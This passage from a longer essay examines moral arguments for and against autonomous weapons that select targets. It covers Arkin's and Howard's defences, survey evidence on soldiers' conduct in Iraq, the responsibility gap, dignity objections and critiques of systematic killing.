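Letting software choose whom to kill might be wrong even for a state that has a just cause and takes as much care over enemy civilians as over its own soldiers. People who consider autonomous killing wrong in itself think a machine should not make this choice even if it chose better than any soldier. Others object because today's software chooses badly, an objection that would disappear if the software improved.

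### Arkin's case for better-behaved machines

Soldiers break the laws of war, and the best moral argument for autonomous weapons is that machines might break them less often. Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), does not expect machines to behave perfectly. He expects them to behave better than people, for six reasons:

- A robot can hold fire when it is unsure of a target, because it doesn't need to protect itself.
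- It can carry sensors that detect more than a soldier's eyes and ears, such as radar that sees through walls.
- It feels no fear or anger, so it won't take revenge for a dead friend.
- It need not ignore information that contradicts what it expected, as people under stress tend to do.
- It can combine information from many sources faster than a person can.
- It can watch the soldiers around it and report their crimes.

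Three of these advantages don't require the machine to choose the target. The operator of a remotely controlled robot can also hold fire, better sensors can send their images to a person, and reporting crimes requires only a camera. Arkin's case for autonomy therefore depends on speed and on freedom from emotion and bias.

As an example of human bias, he cites the USS Vincennes, whose crew reportedly overruled a correct identification of the airliner they shot down. But the Patriot missile system's computer, which has no emotions, also made a fatal mistake in 2003.

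### What American troops admitted in Iraq

Arkin's main evidence about soldiers' conduct is an anonymous US Army survey from 2006. *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007) reports that the Army's researchers questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated non-combatants, meaning they had unnecessarily damaged Iraqi property or hit or kicked someone.

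The answers about attitudes were worse. Arkin reports that only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect, and that 17% would treat all of them as insurgents. 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* said that troops with such thoughts had not acted on them, and credited their leaders and training. She may be right about torture, which she mentioned, but the 10% said that they had acted.

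The survey is good evidence that misconduct was common, but it is weak evidence about wrongful killing, because the 10% figure covers property damage and physical blows. A drone that selects targets replaces the human decision to shoot. The army would still need people to search houses, and a tired patrol could still smash furniture during a search.

Anger explains only part of the misconduct. Very angry troops were nearly twice as likely as calmer ones to mistreat non-combatants. If they made up 30% of the force, removing the extra misconduct linked to their anger would reduce the total by about 23%. Arkin's own list of causes of war crimes includes revenge and pleasure in killing, which software does not feel. But it also includes unclear orders, an enemy who is hard to define, and pressure for a high body count, all of which commanders could pass on to a machine through its instructions.

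Armies can also improve their soldiers' conduct. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) studied an American brigade in Iraq whose leaders spent 60 to 90 minutes discussing ethical problems with small groups of soldiers, using clips from war films such as *Platoon*. The share of surveyed soldiers who reported needless damage to property fell from 13.6% before the training to 5.0% afterwards. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%.

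The researchers surveyed separate random samples of about 400 soldiers before and after the training, with no untrained group for comparison. Heavy combat was the strongest predictor of misconduct, so a few months of lighter combat could explain some of the improvement. Even so, Arkin compares future machines with the soldiers of 2006, and by the time such machines exist, they may have to outperform better-trained soldiers.

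### Howard's qualified defence

The philosopher Don Howard's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* accepts Arkin's standard and argues that an autonomous weapon only has to perform better than the average soldier, not be morally perfect. His example is the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people in October 2015. Arkin's design stops the weapon from firing unless the attack satisfies every legal rule in its software, and those rules would include the coordinates of hospitals. Howard concludes that an autonomous drone with this design would not have fired.

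An autonomous drone can check a target against a list of protected sites only if somebody has loaded their coordinates. American investigators found that the crew at Kunduz had taken off in a hurry without the list, and an autonomous drone launched in the same hurry could have lacked it too. At Minab, American targeting data classified the school as a military facility, so a drone that checked those data would have treated the school as a valid target.

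Kunduz is a better argument for giving software a veto than for letting it choose targets. An army can use a blocking check and still keep a human in the loop. Suppose a person and the software would each wrongly approve two in every 100 attacks on protected sites. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would approve only four in every 10,000. In practice the mistakes would overlap, because both may rely on the same picture or database. But requiring both to agree would never let through more wrongful attacks than using the software alone, although it would take longer and block some lawful attacks.

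Howard argues that Arkin's design is limited because nobody can write a rule for every situation. He and others want to train machines by example, so that the machines develop moral habits much as children do. Arkin objects that an operator could not reliably predict what such a machine would do, and that the machine could not justify its choices. Howard replies that people are unpredictable too, and often invent their justifications afterwards. That is true, but it doesn't help the commander, who has to judge before launch what the weapon is likely to do.

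He qualifies his defence by asking states to test each weapon for its particular job. He says the British Brimstone missile needs only to tell tanks from passenger vehicles inside a set area, while an autonomous guard at a checkpoint would need to make much finer distinctions. He would base the tests on Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which already requires states to review the legality of new weapons. He admits that some reviews are perfunctory, that few states confirm they carry them out regularly, and that a government can avoid a review by calling a new weapon a modification of an old one.

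### Can machines meet the condition?

Arkin and Howard's case works only if the machine obeys the rules on distinction, surrender and proportionality at least as well as people do. In 2013, Arkin called this goal attainable "but not soon and not easily" in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*. He had tested his own prototype only in simulation. He expected autonomous weapons to work in narrow situations in wars between states, not against insurgents, and he supported a moratorium until they met international standards.

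Software has since become much better at recognising objects, and Ukrainian drones now routinely lock on to vehicles. There is far less evidence that software can classify people. No published trial appears to have compared an autonomous weapon with soldiers or drone crews at distinguishing combatants from civilians, recognising surrender and judging proportionality, so nobody has shown that any weapon meets the condition.

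People identify targets less reliably than one might expect. *Crimes of Dispassion*, by Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz, who oppose autonomous weapons, cites research that attributed nearly half of the civilian casualties American forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. But Renic and Schwarz also point out that slightly unfamiliar data can cause software errors, and that frequent updates complicate testing. A weapon that passed its tests may behave differently after an update.

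Surrender is a particular problem because it is rare. Suppose one in every 100 enemy soldiers a drone meets is trying to surrender. A drone that attacked every enemy soldier would be right 99% of the time, but it would also kill everyone who was trying to surrender. High overall accuracy is therefore no evidence that a drone avoids attacking soldiers who surrender, and testers would have to measure that separately.

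Proportionality is hard for another reason. Software might count the people near a bridge, but the value of destroying the bridge depends on the commander's plan and may change within an hour. A commander could avoid part of the problem by forbidding any attack when the drone detects a civilian within, say, 100 metres of the target. The drone would then need to detect civilians but not weigh their lives against the target's military value. This rule would prevent some lawful attacks, and in a town the drone might hardly ever fire.

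Robert Sparrow argued in 2016 that the standard for protecting civilians should be perfection, not the performance of average soldiers. He says an army that negligently kills two civilians for every ten enemy fighters can't excuse itself by showing that others kill three. He is right about negligence, but any weapon can hit the wrong person even when used carefully. Armies accept this risk with artillery, whose shells scatter, so an autonomous weapon isn't wrong just because it sometimes errs. It would be negligent to use one without knowing how often it errs, or when a safer weapon was available.

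### Could a machine fight without killing?

Apart from his claim about psychological harm to soldiers, Riesen also thinks autonomous weapons would allow non-lethal warfare that spares both enemy soldiers and civilians. A soldier who tries to stun an armed man may die if the stun gun fails, but an army that sends a robot instead risks only the robot. He argues on the Blog of the APA that just-war theory already obliges armies to use non-lethal weapons when these can achieve the objective without unnecessary risk to soldiers. If robots replaced soldiers, that obligation would apply much more often.

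Riesen concedes that this argument applies equally to remotely controlled robots. It is therefore a reason to send machines instead of soldiers, but a reason to let the machines choose their targets only if jamming or rock blocks the operator's signal.

The philosopher Nathan Wood uses the same point against autonomous weapons that kill, though he has no objection to ones that don't. In *The Problem with Killer Robots*, he grants supporters of lethal autonomous weapons every claim about future machines, including near-perfect aim, fast judgement and no need for self-protection. He argues that if such a machine can get close to a soldier and disable him, killing him is unnecessary, and unnecessary killing is wrong.

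He also argues that lethal ones would probably be illegal, because international law forbids weapons that cause "superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". This is doubtful, because lawyers usually apply the rule to weapons that hurt people more than is needed to stop them fighting, such as bullets that expand in the body. The law also generally lets armies kill enemy soldiers without first trying to capture them.

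The moral argument is better, but it fits few real missions. A stunned soldier wakes up and fights again unless someone captures him, and a small drone carrying explosives can't take prisoners. Treaties also forbid some of the obvious non-lethal alternatives, including tear gas as a method of warfare and lasers designed to blind people permanently. A robot may also have no non-lethal way to stop a gunman in time when he is about to shoot a hostage. Wood's objection would become stronger as machines improved, because more capable robots would have to kill less often.

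### Who answers for a wrongful death?

In 2007 Sparrow argued that killer robots would create a responsibility gap, in which nobody could fairly be held responsible for a wrongful killing. Simpson and Müller call this the most important argument against such weapons, although they reject it. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An army may fight only in ways that leave somebody responsible for each wrongful death.
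2. The programmer cannot fairly be blamed for a choice that the programmer neither intended nor could predict.
3. The commander cannot fairly be blamed for a choice that the commander did not make and could not control.
4. Blaming the machine is pointless, because it cannot suffer punishment.
5. Therefore it is wrong to use the weapon.

The usual reply is that premise 3 is false. A commander who can't control each of the weapon's choices is still responsible for deciding whether to launch it. Similarly, an artillery officer can't steer a shell after firing it but is still to blame for shelling a crowded market. Arkin takes this view, arguing that the machine has no moral agency, so a human must always be responsible for its use.

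How well this reply works depends on what went wrong. Suppose an autonomous drone kills a farmer:

- If the commander sent it to a town although the army had tested it only in open desert, the commander is to blame.
- If the manufacturer hid a failed test, the manufacturer is to blame.
- If everyone tested and used the drone carefully, and it made an error of the kind that tests had shown would happen once in 10,000 attacks, perhaps nobody is to blame.

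Riesen disagrees about the last case. He thinks responsibility could move to whoever set the "tolerance level", meaning the acceptable rate of error. If an international body allowed too many civilian deaths, its members would be to blame for the farmer's death. But if they had set a reasonable limit, the gap would remain.

Responsibility gaps also exist without autonomy. A careful soldier may shoot a farmer because of an honest and reasonable mistake, and most people would call that a tragedy rather than a crime. Sparrow's first premise is too strong, because it would also forbid ordinary soldiers from fighting. He has accepted that his argument may apply only to machines with much more independence than some now in development, which arguably just carry out their users' intentions.

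The remaining objection is practical. Investigators can question a soldier about an honest mistake, but they may be unable to reconstruct why a neural network targeted a farmer. And when several companies and offices shared the work, each can blame another. Governments can reduce both problems by requiring the weapon to record its sensor data and by making a named officer responsible for each launch. They could also promise in advance to compensate victims whether or not anyone was at fault.

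Keeping a human in the loop does not guarantee that anyone is held accountable either. People were involved at every stage of the Minab strike, but the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for it.

### Does it matter that nobody chose the victim?

The objection from dignity would apply even if the machine made no mistakes and someone took full responsibility. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was the UN's expert on unlawful killings, objected that a machine's targets have "no avenue, futile or not, of appealing to the humanity of the enemy". *Crimes of Dispassion* quotes his argument and endorses a version of it. Peter Asaro, an American philosopher, argued in 2012 that people must not give an unsupervised machine the authority to kill, because a killing is arbitrary unless a person has considered whether it is justified.

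Sparrow makes the most careful version of this argument in a 2016 article. He starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that even in war we must treat an enemy as a person, and that whatever we deliberately do to him must express an attitude towards him. A soldier who decides that a man is a fighter, and not a civilian with a right to be spared, has at least considered him as a person, but if software decides, it seems that nobody has.

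The best reply is that artillery and mines also kill without regard to the person. A gunner who shells a map square does not know who is there, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. Their victims cannot appeal to anyone either. If killing this way makes autonomous weapons wrong, much of ordinary warfare is wrong too.

Sparrow accepts that one can see the robot as a tool, so that the person who launches it is the one who kills. He agrees that an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 km away doesn't know the victims either. But he adds that people are uneasy about mines and anonymous long-range killing too, so the comparison may be a reason to object to those weapons rather than to accept robots.

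Sparrow therefore turns to the attitude that using the weapon expresses. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the dead soldier no pain, yet it is a war crime because it shows contempt for him. Custom partly determines what counts as mutilation. Sparrow argues that most people already see sending a robot to kill someone as contemptuous, and that this shared attitude is enough to justify a ban. He admits that the result is weaker than many critics would like.

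Sparrow's argument for a ban is weaker because customs change. In survey experiments published in 2016, Michael Horowitz found that Americans became more willing to accept autonomous weapons when told that the weapons would be militarily useful or that rivals were building them. If people got used to the weapons, Sparrow's reason for banning them would fade, even though the weapons themselves hadn't changed. Our duty to respect the dead has survived many changes in burial customs, but it's unclear that a similar duty requires a human to choose each target.

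Acting on the objection could also lead to more civilian deaths if machines become more accurate. In the earlier village example, an army could clear the village only with infantry, who would kill ten civilians, or with autonomous robots, which would kill eight. If the army kept people in charge for the sake of dignity, two more civilians would die, and the villagers might reasonably prefer the robots. Sparrow replies that villagers' consent means little when the same army threatens them either way. That is true, but it doesn't show that the army respects them more by choosing the option that is more dangerous to them.

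Heyns's point is strongest when the weapon is close enough for its camera to show the victim. Nobody expects a shell fired from 20 km away to detect raised hands, but a drone hovering above a trench has a camera pointed at the man. Ruslan Anitin survived because somebody was watching and could change their mind. A drone that reliably recognised surrender would avoid much of the practical loss from removing that person. The belief that a person owes it to another person to make the decision would remain, and no test of accuracy could settle whether it is true.

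### Does systematic killing degrade those who do it?

Many of the worst crimes in history were organised and carried out calmly, not in the anger that Arkin worries about. Renic and Schwarz argue that autonomous weapons belong to this history of systematic killing, which they think degrades both the people it targets and those who carry it out. They say that autonomous weapons are not morally equivalent to genocide.

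Their closest military example is Vietnam. American commanders under Robert McNamara, a defence secretary who had run the Ford Motor Company, measured success by counting enemy dead. This gave soldiers a reason to count any dead Vietnamese person as an enemy, and the definition of an enemy widened until somebody could be suspected for wearing ordinary clothes.

To explain how decent people take part in such killing, Renic and Schwarz use three processes that the psychologist Herbert Kelman identified, and apply each to autonomous weapons:

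| Process | In earlier killing | With autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | People obey because a legitimate authority approves | Operators defer to a machine that seems more objective than they are |
| Routinisation | Each person concentrates on a small task and not on its meaning | Designers, testers and operators each handle one part of the process |
| Dehumanisation | Officials reduce people to a category | Software reduces people to data that match a pattern |

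The best reply is that all of this is about institutions rather than autonomy itself. People did the killing in Vietnam, under commanders who rewarded it, and an army with a quota of dead enemies will probably commit crimes even with rifles. Renic and Schwarz concede that the problem is not specific to any one technology. Their most recent example is the American drone campaign, in which people approved the strikes. Barack Obama later said that "the machinery of it started becoming too easy". An army with strict limits and honest investigations might use autonomous weapons with restraint.

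But autonomy can make a bad institution worse, because it removes people who might refuse. In 1968, while American soldiers were killing villagers at My Lai, the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between the soldiers and some of the surviving villagers and got the villagers out. Most of the soldiers obeyed their orders, so human presence is a weak safeguard, but if autonomous weapons were sent to attack everyone in a village, there would be no soldier or pilot there to refuse or intervene.

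Howard recalls a student who argued the opposite, that if remote warfare dehumanises drone operators, the solution is to take them out of the loop. Howard doubts the premise, since operators often get to know the people they watch. Renic and Schwarz acknowledge in a note that dehumanisation in the drone campaign happened mainly at the level of policy, and that crews often felt close to their targets. If so, replacing the crews would keep the officials who dehumanised the targets and remove some of the people who saw them most clearly as human beings.

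Arkin's machines would do the most good in an army whose leaders want to obey the law but whose soldiers sometimes lose control. They would do the most harm under leaders who want civilians dead, because they would carry out orders to kill them without hesitation. Designers could program the machines to reject unlawful orders, but a government planning a massacre would remove that restriction beforehand. Renic and Schwarz rely on history and do not measure whether users of autonomous weapons become less restrained, so the size of this danger is unknown.

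### Which objections could better technology answer?

The objections differ in whether engineers could answer them, and in how far they cover attacks on equipment as well as people.

| Objection | Could better technology answer it? | Attacks on people | Attacks on equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software can't tell fighters from civilians | Yes, in principle | Applies fully | Weaker, though civilians may be nearby |
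| It can't recognise surrender or serious injury | Perhaps | Applies fully | Applies if there is a crew |
| It can't judge proportionality | Partly, since people must still decide how much harm is acceptable | Applies if civilians are nearby | Applies if civilians are nearby |
| Nobody answers for mistakes | Partly, through better records and more predictable software | Applies | Applies if someone is wrongly killed |
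| It violates human dignity | No | Applies fully | Disputed for crewed equipment, absent for empty equipment |
| Systematic killing degrades those who do it | No, because the remedy is institutional | Applies fully | Weaker |
| Killing is unnecessary if a machine can disable people (Wood) | No, better technology makes it stronger | Applies fully | Applies if people are inside |

Only the dignity objection treats the machine's choice as wrong in itself. The responsibility gap would be a reason to reject the weapons if nobody could close it, but states largely can. Renic and Schwarz identify a serious danger whose size depends on who uses the weapons and under what rules.

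Some attacks on equipment put nobody's dignity at stake, such as when a Harpy destroys an unattended radar or a Phalanx shoots down a missile. But a tank usually has a crew, and its members die just as surely as they would if the software had selected them individually. One reply is that the software chose the tank, not the crew, and that soldiers who stay in a fighting vehicle can expect it to be attacked. However, the crew may climb out and try to surrender, and the drone then needs the same ability to recognise surrender as one that targets people on foot.

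The purpose of the equipment also matters. The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia had apparently gone to attack an object at a petrol station. A rule that let machines select any object would permit much more than one limited to equipment that is military by nature, such as radars and incoming missiles, in places where civilians are unlikely to be.
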